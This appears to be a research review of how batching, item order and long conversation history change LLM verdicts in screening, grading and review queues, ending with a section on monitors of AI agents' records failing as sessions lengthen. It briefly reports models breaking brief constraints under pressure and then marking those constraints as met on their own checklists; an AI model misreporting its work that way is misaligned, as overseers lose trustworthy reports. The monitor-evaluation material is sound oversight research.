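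The direction of the change depended on the share of studies that were relevant. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% of candidates were relevant, batching raised Llama's inclusion rate by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered it by 25.3 points. Llama may have been drifting towards including a moderate share of every batch, much as people who bracket narrowly try to keep each session balanced. This is only a possibility, since just one of the reviews was balanced. Telling Llama the true share of relevant studies changed none of its 6,642 batched decisions.

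Adding a sentence to the batched prompt changed none of Llama's decisions, so random variation probably explains little of its 5.6% to 26.7% flip rates. The same sentence changed up to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's batched decisions, so a good part of that model's flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Order, place and neighbours

Moving an item to a new random batch changes its neighbours, their order, and the item's own position in the list. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by changing some and keeping the others fixed. When Qwen3-8B judged comments for harm, an entirely new batch changed 14.9% of its decisions. Reordering the same 25 comments changed 12.8%, so new neighbours account for the remaining 2.1 points. Replacing all of a comment's neighbours but keeping its position changed 13.0%, so position accounts for the remaining 1.9 points.

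Flip rates depend on how many items lie near the cut-off, so the researchers also applied this subtraction to the variance in scores. The averages below cover the five small models on harm and grading:

| What changes | Average share of the batch's influence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| The item's own slot | 22% | 9% to 32% |
| Which items are the neighbours | 15% | 1% to 25% |
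| Slot and neighbours in combination | 7% | −7% to 18% |

The true shares cannot be negative, so the −7% reflects sampling error. Order matters most, so sorting the same 25 proposals differently could change several of the verdicts.

Verdicts were more stable for the first item in a batch than for later ones. When the researchers kept an item in first place and reordered most of its neighbours, 4.0% of decisions changed, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the four other slots they tested, which ranged from seventh to last. No earlier verdicts can influence the first one. Fatigue should make the last slot clearly less stable than the seventh, but the later slots differed little. This test measured stability rather than accuracy, so it does not rule out a decline in accuracy along the batch.

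To find out what carries the influence, Xie and Alanwar interrupted the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited what it had in front of it, and let it continue. Each edit used material from another batch:

| Edit | Decisions changed on the chosen item |
|---|---|
| Replace the earlier verdicts, keep the neighbours' texts | 7% to 23% |
| Replace the neighbours' texts, keep the earlier verdicts | 9% to 26% |
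| Replace both | 9% to 22% |

Both the texts and the verdicts therefore matter. Replacing both changed no more decisions than replacing only one, perhaps because a mismatch between texts and verdicts itself disrupts the model's grading. The content of the earlier verdicts also matters, as it seems to for human judges. In further edits, lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, while substituting the verdicts the model gives when it grades those items alone changed only 2% to 12%.

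### Voting over several orders

An obvious remedy is to run each batch in several random orders and take the majority verdict on each item. Suppose for the moment that only the order matters. Voting then works well for items that lean strongly one way and poorly for close calls:

| Chance of rejection in one order | Flips between two single orders | Flips between two votes over nine orders |
|---|---|---|
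| 90% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 42% | 18% |
| 60% | 48% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most flips come from close calls, so their number falls slowly as more orders are added. Averaging scores over nine orders would divide the variance due to order by nine. Flips grow with the square root of that variance, so about a third of them would remain. A majority vote does worse because it ignores how far each score is from the cut-off. On Xie and Alanwar's figures, voting over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips even if neighbours had no lasting effect.

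Voting across orders can't average out the effect that the other items in the prompt have on an item's grade, because all nine orders contain the same 25 items. When the researchers ran the votes, three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips, five left 60% to 69%, and nine left 52% to 60%, at nine times the cost of a single order. Their model predicts that 4.5% to 8.9% of items would still flip however many orders were used.

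Taking a majority vote over entirely different batches removes the effect of particular neighbours, but it does not recover the verdict an item gets when graded alone, because being in a batch shifts some verdicts in a consistent direction. A single random batch disagreed with the verdict from grading alone on 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and the majority of 15 random batches still disagreed on 8.4% to 17.8%.

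Grading an item alone does not always give the better verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the 15-batch majority disagreed with the verdict given alone, the majority matched the human label more than half the time. The verdict given alone is a sensible baseline because other items cannot influence it, but checking whether it is right requires human labels or some other outside standard.

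Training can reduce the effect of order with fewer passes through the model than voting. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that score several documents in one prompt and keep those above a threshold. Five trained models ranked documents almost equally well, but the set each model kept overlapped by only 66% to 84% across different orders of the same documents. The researchers then trained models with a penalty for giving the same document different scores in different orders. One pass through such a model gave more consistent selections than averaging ten orders from an untrained one. The penalty covers only changes of order among the same documents, so it does not directly address the effect of grading a document alongside different ones.

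### Flips in commercial models

Most of these flip rates come from small open models, but two commercial models, Jev and GPT-5-mini, were also tested. Jev picks from fixed options. In an earlier study that Xie and Alanwar summarise, grading comments 16 at a time instead of singly changed 9.2% of Jev's decisions on one Chinese test set and 10.7% on another. Two runs of identical batches differed on only 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions, respectively. Jev answers separately for each item instead of writing a list of verdicts, so its earlier verdicts cannot have caused the changes. GPT-5-mini's flip rates in literature screening ranged from 1.3% to 14.0%, subject to the doubt about random variation noted above.

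There appear to be no published flip rates for the strongest models of 2026. Fagerberg and colleagues repeated every condition ten times, but they always kept the abstracts in the same order, and they reported averages. A model's size doesn't reliably predict how sensitive it is to new batches. The larger versions of Gemma-4 and GLM-4 were less sensitive than the smaller ones, but in the Qwen3 family, sensitivity fell with size on grading and not on harm. A model that is stable under small changes in wording can still be affected by the other items in the prompt. A trivial change such as renaming the labels altered 24% of verdicts in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and about 1% in the 8-billion-parameter version, but batching still altered 13% in the larger model.

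Anyone running a review queue can measure this without knowing the right answers. They can judge the queue twice in different random batches, and a third time in the original batches with the labels renamed, then compare how many verdicts change in each case. Items whose verdicts change are good candidates for a person to check. But an item that keeps its verdict could still be unstable, since one with p = 0.9 gets matching verdicts from two batches 82% of the time.

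## One screening queue judged by people and by models

Most experiments on batch size compare a model only with itself, but Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, gave the same queue to people and models. One researcher, a team of four assistants and three commercial models each screened 1,131 abstracts in March 2026 to decide which papers deserved a full reading. The models made seven complete passes in total. The researchers, at the University of Würzburg, registered their plan before screening began, and the people finished before the first model started.

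### The task and the rule for doubtful papers

The queue came from a real literature review about how people read meaning into each other's gaze. Database searches found 5,291 papers, and Figalová, who led the review, removed 4,160 of them based on their titles alone. The remaining papers were less obvious and could not be sorted by matching words. For example, an eye-tracking study fell outside the review if it didn't address what a look means to others. A study of a robot's gaze belonged in the review if it examined how people interpreted that gaze.

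Reviewers could include a paper, exclude it, exclude it but note its reference list as useful, or mark it "unclear" if the title and abstract gave too little information to decide confidently. Unclear papers went forward with the included ones. Anyone who follows this rule will keep many papers that turn out to be irrelevant. Each of these takes one extra reading, but a relevant paper that is wrongly excluded is lost to the review. The models' prompt and the human reviewers' manual contained the same rule. GPT-5.4 helped draft the prompt, which may have given it an advantage over the Gemini models.

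The researchers split the queue into 11 files of 100 papers and one of 31. After a practice round on 28 papers, each assistant screened between 200 and 331, with no overlap. Figalová screened all 1,131 alone. In the file runs, the model received each of the 12 files in a new conversation. In the all-at-once runs, it received the whole queue in one spreadsheet. GPT-5.4 also worked through the files ten papers at a time, giving a reason for each verdict and waiting for the word "next" before continuing.

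### How 316 papers came to count as eligible

Only a full reading can settle whether a paper is eligible, and Figalová did not read all 1,131. A paper qualified for a full reading if at least one of four screenings had kept it: Figalová's own, the team's, GPT-5.4's first file run or Gemini 3's file run. Of the 922 papers that qualified, the researchers could obtain 859. Figalová judged 316 of those eligible and 543 ineligible.

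Recall in this study means the share of those 316 that a reviewer kept. Nobody read the 209 papers that all four screenings had rejected, so some eligible papers may be missing from the count. GPT-5.4's groups-of-ten run, which came later, kept 13 of the 209. The researchers rechecked those 13 abstracts and found that 11 were clearly out of scope and two would have needed a full reading.

### Files, groups of ten and the whole queue

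| Reviewer | Papers kept, of 1,131 | Eligible papers kept, of 316 | Ineligible papers kept, of 543 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová alone | 477 (42.2%) | 262 (82.9%) | 178 |
| Team of four | 509 (45.0%) | 260 (82.3%) | 208 |
| GPT-5.4, files | 493 (43.6%) | 261 (82.6%) | 202 |
| GPT-5.4, files, repeat run | 509 (45.0%) | 262 (82.9%) | 208 |
| GPT-5.4, groups of ten | 503 (44.5%) | 252 (79.7%) | 204 |
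| GPT-5.4, all at once | 391 (34.6%) | 211 (66.8%) | 153 |
| Gemini 3, files | 714 (63.1%) | 244 (77.2%) | 427 |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 667 (59.0%) | 209 (66.1%) | 335 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files | 641 (56.7%) | 265 (83.9%) | 317 |

With separate files, GPT-5.4 did about as well as the people, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Figalová and the team gave the same verdict on 72.8% of papers, GPT-5.4 and Figalová on 71.2%, and GPT-5.4 and the team on 74.0%. A human recall of 82% to 83% is not unusually low for screening. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best human recall on a test drawn from medical reviews was 77.5%.

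When GPT-5.4 screened the whole queue in one conversation, it kept 102 fewer papers overall. The net reduction consisted of 50 eligible papers, 49 ineligible ones and three that nobody read in full. The run therefore lost about one eligible paper for each ineligible paper it spared the researchers.

The way the researchers verified eligibility favours the file runs. A paper kept only by a file run could count among the 316 eligible papers, but one kept only by an all-at-once run could not. For GPT-5.4, this bias is too small to explain the gap. The two human screenings together kept 310 of the 316, so at most six were included only because a model kept them. The all-at-once run kept only 27 papers that nobody read in full. Even if all 27 had been eligible, GPT-5.4 would have found 238 eligible papers in that run, still fewer than the 261 it found in files.

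The groups-of-ten run needed the most prompting and did slightly worse than the two file runs. It had the full file of about 100 papers in its context from the start, so it did not test screening ten papers at a time. GPT-5.4 copied its verdicts into a spreadsheet at the end of each file, and the researchers did not check every row against the conversation. The gap of nine or ten papers is small enough to be due to chance or copying errors.

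### How GPT-5.4's judgement changed

Figalová and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity or criterion, but their counts are enough to do it. Here "yes" means keeping a paper, so the hit rate is the same as recall, the false-alarm rate is the share of the 543 ineligible papers that a reviewer kept, and a stricter criterion (a higher c) loses papers. The formulas give these values:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
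|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová alone | 0.829 | 0.328 | 1.40 | −0.25 |
| Team of four | 0.823 | 0.383 | 1.22 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, files | 0.826 | 0.372 | 1.26 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 0.668 | 0.282 | 1.01 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3, files | 0.772 | 0.786 | −0.05 | −0.77 |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 0.661 | 0.617 | 0.12 | −0.36 |

GPT-5.4 became both less sensitive and stricter. When it received the papers in files, it leaned towards keeping them about as strongly as the team did, as the rule for doubtful papers required. It no longer leaned that way when it received everything at once.

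The stricter criterion caused most of the fall in recall. The two formulas together imply that z(H) = d′/2 − c, so each measure can be changed while the other is held fixed. The change in criterion alone would have lowered recall from 82.6% to about 71%, while the change in sensitivity alone would have lowered it to about 79%. The evidence for the change in criterion is also stronger. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the rise in c is more than five standard errors, while the fall in d′ is slightly less than two. This test is rough because both runs used the same papers, and it probably overstates the uncertainty.

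A firmer instruction to keep doubtful papers might therefore recover much of the lost recall, but it would not restore the old performance. With d′ at 1.01, a reviewer can reach 82.6% recall only by keeping about 47% of the ineligible papers. In files, GPT-5.4 kept 37%, a difference of more than 50 papers to read in full.

An analyst could use the study's data to test the formulas' assumption that signals and noise have equal spread, because "include", "unclear" and "exclude" form a three-step rating scale. Counting only "include" as a yes, and then counting "unclear" as well, would give two pairs of hit and false-alarm rates for each run. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, when these pairs are plotted as z-scores, the slope of the line through them is the spread for noise divided by the spread for signals. A slope of one would support the assumption. The researchers have published every verdict,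 so the analyst would not need to run the models again.

### Gemini 3 kept most of the queue either way

On this calculation, Gemini 3 could hardly tell eligible papers from ineligible ones. In files, it kept 77% of the eligible papers and 79% of the ineligible ones. Like GPT-5.4's, its criterion became less lenient when it received everything at once, but its sensitivity appears to have risen slightly.

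That rise is probably an artefact of which papers the researchers read. Gemini 3's file run was one of the four screenings that sent papers forward, so any irrelevant paper it kept could end up among the 543. The overlaps between the four screenings imply that at least 136 papers went forward only because this run kept them. The irrelevant papers that all four screenings rejected are absent from the 543, which makes the file run's false-alarm rate look worse than it was. The opposite error favoured the all-at-once run, which kept at least 60 of the 209 papers that all four screenings had rejected, none of which count as false alarms.

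One alternative is to treat every paper that nobody read as ineligible. Gemini 3's d′ then falls from 0.55 with the papers in files to 0.26 with them all at once, instead of rising. GPT-5.4's falls from 1.51 to 1.20, much as before. This mislabels any unread papers that were eligible, but it treats the runs more evenly.

A comparison with random selection also suggests that Gemini 3 got worse when it screened the queue all at once. A reviewer who kept 63.1% of the queue at random would find about 63.1% of the eligible papers. Gemini 3 kept that share when it screened the queue in files and found 77.2% of the eligible papers, a gain of 14 points over random selection. When it screened the queue all at once, it kept 59.0% and found 66.1%, a gain of seven points. Its recall of 66% is much less impressive than GPT-5.4's 67%, because GPT-5.4 kept only 34.6% of the queue.

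### The same run twice

The researchers repeated GPT-5.4's first file run the next day with the same prompt, files and order. The overall results hardly changed, with recall at 82.6% in the first run and 82.9% in the second. But the model's decisions differed on 94 papers, or 8.3% of the queue. It kept 39 of these only in the first run and 55 only in the second. Of the 94 papers, 29 were eligible, including 14 kept only in the first run and 15 only in the second.

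These 94 disagreements are a baseline for the all-at-once run, which differed from the first file run on 198 papers. Chance variation between runs could account for roughly half of those differences, but not for their direction. The all-at-once run dropped 150 papers that the file run had kept and added only 48, whereas the repeat run's changes were closer to balanced. Gemini 3's file run was not repeated, so there is no such baseline for the 425 papers on which its two runs disagreed.

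Running GPT-5.4 twice added little because the two runs mostly missed the same papers. Each missed about 17% of the eligible ones. If those misses had been independent, both runs would have missed about nine papers. They both missed 40. The two human screenings had similar individual recall, but only six of the 316 escaped them both:

| Keep a paper if either would keep it | Eligible papers kept | Papers to read in full |
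|---|---|---|
| Figalová and the team | 310 (98.1%) | 647 |
| Figalová and GPT-5.4, files | 307 (97.2%) | 648 |
| The team and GPT-5.4, files | 296 (93.7%) | 648 |
| Figalová and Gemini 3.1 Pro, files | 310 (98.1%) | 762 |
| GPT-5.4, files, both runs | 276 (87.3%) | 548 |

The pairs that include Figalová have an advantage, because Figalová alone also decided which papers were eligible. A reviewer who interprets the criteria in a particular way when screening will probably interpret them the same way when judging eligibility. Seven eligible papers were each kept by only one of the nine screenings, and in six cases that screening was Figalová's. A different judge might have called some of these papers ineligible. Even so, GPT-5.4 added 36 eligible papers to the team's 260, compared with 15 from a second run of GPT-5.4.

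### Whether the long context was to blame

The all-at-once runs look like long-context degradation, which is plausible given the length of the queue. If a title and abstract take about 350 tokens, a file of 100 holds 35,000 tokens and the whole queue nearly 400,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports the model's scores on MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out the right passage from several near-identical ones in a long conversation. With eight such passages, GPT-5.4 scored 90.5% at 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and 57.5% at 256,000 to 512,000.

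However, GPT-5.4 may never have had the whole queue in its context. The researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini websites, as most review teams would. OpenAI offered the million-token version of GPT-5.4 to software developers but kept ChatGPT's context limit the same as for the previous model. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also run Python code on uploaded files, so it could have read the spreadsheet in pieces or sorted the papers by keyword without reading them all. A keyword filter would tend to miss papers that discuss the meaning of gaze in unexpected words.

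ChatGPT probably used code for at least part of the task. The instructions asked for a table that repeated every title and abstract, and ChatGPT produced the spreadsheet in under six minutes. Generating it token by token would have required more than 1,000 tokens a second. Code that only copied the text would not have harmed the verdicts, but nobody can tell from the results whether it did anything else.

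Figalová and colleagues do not name a cause. They mention context length, the way the model divides attention among papers, limits on reply length and the behaviour of the website as possible causes. They did not vary these factors one at a time, and each model had only one all-at-once run. Both models completed their file and all-at-once runs on the same day, so a hidden update is an unlikely explanation. Length alone need not cause such a loss, since Fagerberg and colleagues saw almost none with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in its largest batch. They bypassed the website and used more clear-cut criteria.

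### Hours of human work

Figalová logged 1,176 minutes (19.6 hours) of screening, at 1.04 minutes per paper. The assistants together logged 1,628 minutes, at 1.44 minutes per paper. These times are self-reported and exclude breaks, and the assistants' total also excludes about three hours of training and practice. GPT-5.4 took 46 minutes to screen the whole queue at once, and 66 and 52 minutes in its two file runs. A person had to attend to the website for only a minute or two in the first run and perhaps 12 to 24 minutes in each of the others.

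The all-at-once run was therefore the quickest per paper, at about 2.5 seconds compared with 3.5 and 2.8. The model might have done less work on each paper, just as Fregnan's programmers spent less time on the last file. But two identical file runs differed by 14 minutes, so the website's speed could explain the gap just as well.

The study did not measure human fatigue. Figalová spread the work over 15 days and the assistants over 12, and the paper does not report accuracy by hour or by place in the queue. Figalová judged at least three times as many papers as any assistant and had about the same recall as the team, but this is weak evidence about endurance because Figalová also knew the subject best and later set the standard. The human screeners, who worked at their own pace and could stop whenever they liked, found about 83% of the eligible papers.

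The published verdicts might still show whether the models got worse as they moved down the list. An analyst could take GPT-5.4's file run as the baseline and count how many eligible papers the all-at-once run lost in each successive hundred. Comparing the two runs on the same papers would control for the queue's non-random order. Losses concentrated in the last few hundred papers would resemble a tiring reviewer's errors, while losses spread evenly from the first hundred onwards would point to the size of the task or the way ChatGPT handled the file.

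## Reviewing in one continuing conversation

GPT-5.4's groups-of-ten run used a series of continuing sessions, so the model's earlier verdicts stayed in its context. This run did only slightly worse than the file runs. Researchers have measured much larger drops in performance on tasks where each answer depends on everything that came before.

### Keeping a running account

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models in conversations of 100 turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. Each message contained a report of events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or a payment from a budget, and a question about the current state. Software calculated the correct answers. Şenol first set the difficulty separately for each model so that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard.

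Each model went through 30 conversations in two ways. With the full history, it received every earlier message and its own replies. With a verified state summary, it received only the latest message and a correct account of the state so far that the software generated.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
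| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions cannot explain the drop in accuracy. In the conversations where every question was easy, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

However, the models may not have become less accurate on each update as the conversation went on. If a model updates its account correctly 90% of the time and never fixes a mistake, the probability that the account is right after 20 turns is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An alert bookkeeper who made errors at the same rate and never fixed them would do just as badly.

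The summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct state at the same time. The gap of 52 to 59 points over the whole conversation therefore shows how much the summary helps, but not which of these changes is responsible. Şenol expects summaries written by the model itself to help less. The models tested were also fairly weak. A newer one, Gemma 4 31B, scored too high for the test to be informative, even on the reserve questions.

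A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the model's own replies. Şenol revealed 48 school maths problems piece by piece over four to nine turns, then compared final answers with and without the model's earlier replies in the context. Removing the replies raised the success rate from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's rate rose from 85% to 96%, which could be chance. When Mistral's earlier requests for more information were left in the context, it often kept asking after it had everything it needed.

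When the proposals in a queue draw on one shared budget, the reviewer needs a running account and should get the remaining balance from software. Unrelated proposals don't require a running account.

### Why the quality signals gave no warning

Operators of such a system usually don't have the correct answers, so Şenol tested three signals that don't require them: consistency (how often repeated answers to the same question agree), coherence (the absence of contradictions between successive steps of reasoning) and stability (how similar the wording of repeated replies is). Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data on all three. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47 and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64 overall, but it rose between turns 6 and 15, as accuracy halved.

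All three signals compare the model's outputs with each other. A model that has adopted a wrong balance can reason from it without contradiction and reach the same wrong answer every time. Automatic alarms also need a period of good performance as a reference, but the decline began almost at once.

Even a supervisor who knows some of the right answers can easily miss a decline. Suppose accuracy is normally p₀ and falls to p₁. An alarm based on the average of n checked answers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall, needs a drop of at least

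p₀ − p₁ = [1.64√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √n

If an AI reviewer is normally 80% accurate and 20 of its answers are checked, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 120 answers from six conversations lowers this to about 10 points. The same arithmetic applies to spot checks on a human reviewer.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on each turn without counting errors carried over from earlier turns. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

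To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's past replies so that a chosen share were wrong. If the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors must also be lowering it, because the length has not changed.

Smaller models showed both effects. Very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse as the share of errors in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and that after many mistakes another mistake is likely.

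Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or it may have helped that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their last total worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then fell more sharply.

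Reasoning does not protect models in every task. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models shown a wrong solution tend to make structurally similar errors, even when the prompt marks the solution as wrong. In a review queue, this risk is probably greatest when an applicant resubmits a proposal and the old assessment is still in the conversation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a similar case where a score attached to a revised text carries over into the next assessment.

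Sinha and colleagues found more encouraging results for unrelated items. Models stayed nearly perfect throughout long conversations when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, with no running total. But looking up a number takes no judgement, unlike deciding a close call on a proposal.

### How earlier verdicts affect a close call

According to *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), Echterhoff and colleagues showed in 2024 that the order and framing of earlier information shift models' decisions. Student admissions were one of their test cases. Temkit asked 12 newer models whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. The models judged each of 63 items both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

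Earlier questions changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The shift was about twice as large for items that received varying verdicts when judged alone. On average, five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty, although in one small model the probability of "yes" kept rising with more turns. In a control on code review, 50 general-knowledge questions moved GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts by 5 percentage points, while 50 evenly split reviews moved them by 30. Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier reviews rather than the conversation's length.

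Temkit concludes that a conversation's history shifts verdicts towards its most common answer, and that mostly-"no" histories shift them more. The paper's measurements contradict this for code review. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 13%, so "no" could have gained at most 13 points, not 30. Mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both raised the probability of "yes".

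If the scores for all 12 models follow the paper's definition, "yes" became about 11 points more common after mostly-"no" histories and 5 points more common after mostly-"yes" ones. This looks like a general shift toward "yes" plus a contrast effect.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of earlier verdicts from the effect of the cases themselves. They gave models a refund policy, a borderline request and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 42 points in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 in GPT-5.6 Luna.

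The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, reviewers approved the new request 26 and 21 points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. The effects of a reviewer's past verdicts and past cases can therefore partly cancel out.

Tests with near-copies overstate what happens in most queues. When the past cases came from a different request under the same policy, changing their decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points, while the contrast effect of their facts was still 22 points. In a separate test, reasoning reduced the influence of recorded decisions from 55 points to 38.

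Yao and colleagues also tested a real sequence, in which DeepSeek itself decided three clear-cut cases before a borderline one. Its approval rate for the borderline request was 9 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials. This is consistent with a contrast effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Restating a rule and following it

An AI reviewer late in a session might apply the rules badly because the instructions are now far back in the text. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether models can still state their rules when they break them. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user kept asking for something more novel or one more component. After each of the first five turns,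 Kruthof asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints.

The restatements were 97.3% accurate. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of final proposals that stretched or broke at least one constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The range was 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 was the judge. Opus scored most departures as minor, but human raters also found clear violations in 36.6% of the proposals they checked that were written after the pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

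Forgetting cannot explain this decline, because the brief was always in the context and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the available space. The decline also came too early for anything like tiredness. Gemini Flash-Lite's rate of departures from the brief rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. Adherence fell less when the user just wrote "Continue", so the content of the requests mattered more than their number.

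Reminders helped some models. Making the model go back over the brief twice during the conversation cut the rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed it for Llama. The models' own checklists did not help. In 229 cases where a commercial model's final checklist included a constraint the proposal had departed from, the model marked the constraint as met in 223 and flagged it in none.

These models were writing proposals under pressure from a user, not reviewing them. But the result undermines the obvious check of asking a model to state the rules during a long review session. A correct answer shows that the model can still find the rules in its context, but testing whether it applies them requires giving it proposals with known faults and checking its verdicts.

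### Anchoring, tiredness and resets

Anchoring on one's own earlier answers can look like tiredness, since both make later work worse than earlier work. Correcting the earlier mistakes separates the two, because it would not make a tired person any less tired. Sinha and colleagues did this by rewriting models' conversation histories. Replacing wrong answers with right ones restored the largest models to near-perfect accuracy at turn 100, with the same number of preceding turns and no pause.

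Earlier cases also influence rested human reviewers. Temkit did not test human reviewers, so its tests don't show whether models drift more than people would after the same series of cases.

A context reset removes the wrong totals and the accumulated verdicts. Keeping only the most recent turns, a milder version of a reset, also improved accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' task, because the latest total contains everything needed for the next step. But a reviewer who must remember a conflict of interest from 40 proposals earlier would lose that information if only recent turns were kept.

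Resets can also remove a useful sense of how the rules apply that the reviewer has picked up from earlier cases. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek 24 invented cases that each turned on one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. It decided 79.9% correctly when it saw each case alone and 93.8% when it first saw three correctly decided cases of the same kind. When the decisions in those examples were reversed, it still scored 81.2%, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing which calculation to make. With so few cases, the difference between the scores with correct and reversed examples could be chance.

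Temkit's data may show the same benefit. If the scores were calculated as defined, a history of earlier reviews moved verdicts towards the intended answers overall, although Temkit counted borderline items as "yes".

A model keeps this calibration after a reset only if someone puts it back into the context. For the queue of 96 proposals, three examples with their verdicts would add about 3,300 tokens to each new context, far less than the 106,000 that the full session reaches. The examples should be clear-cut, and a person should check their verdicts, because a wrong verdict could decide the outcome for a borderline proposal that closely resembles the example.

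## Monitors reading long records of an AI agent's work

A monitor often judges one long record of an agent's work instead of a queue of separate items. These records can run to hundreds of pages, and evaluators use models to help read them, according to *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) lengthened agents' sessions from 2 to 64 turns to test whether monitors get worse as the record grows.

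The monitors guarded a service shared by several customers. In each session, a customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the agent stated a value halfway through its work. The monitor had to approve the session if the value came from that customer's data and block it if it came from another's. Xu drew both customers' values from the same small pool and assigned them at random, so a session with a leak looked exactly like one without. The monitor could detect a leak only by comparing the session with a second record, which made each leak a cross-item problem.

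### Balanced accuracy at different lengths

Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean sessions they approved. In terms of the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

balanced accuracy = ½(H + 1 − F)

Ordinary accuracy makes a monitor that never objects look better than it is. If three of 96 proposals are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is right 97% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as one who blocks everything or decides by coin toss.

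The records themselves also limit a monitor's balanced accuracy. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F, can't exceed the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that a leak and a clean session produce a record of any given kind. Balanced accuracy therefore can't exceed ½ + ½TV. If leaks and clean sessions are equally likely to produce any given record, TV is zero and no monitor can do better than 50%.

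With a single record, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Length didn't reduce accuracy because there was no evidence to miss. The monitors' behavior may still have changed with length, since a monitor that went from approving everything to blocking everything would have scored 50% throughout.

In other conditions, the monitor also received a second record, which Xu made by running the same request again after changing the other customer's data. Some monitors also received a rule telling them to block the session if the two stated values differed. These are the average scores:

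| What the monitor received | Single exchange | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| One record, with an instruction to imagine the second | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Two records | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| Two records and the rule | 90.0% | 86.3% |

Longer sessions seem to have worsened monitors' performance more when the monitors had to work out for themselves what to compare. The results are only roughly comparable because the first column covers nine models and the length test covered seven.

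With both records and the rule, the average over the seven models declined smoothly as sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, but no single model followed that curve. Five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points, while Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points. If those two had each lost 39 points and the other five had stayed level, the average would have fallen by 11 points, even though no model had lost that amount.

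Xu describes the two models as nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. A drop of 39 points from near 100% leaves a score of about 60%, which could mean that a model catches 60% of leaks but also blocks 40% of clean sessions. The two models' scores on short sessions did not distinguish them from the rest.

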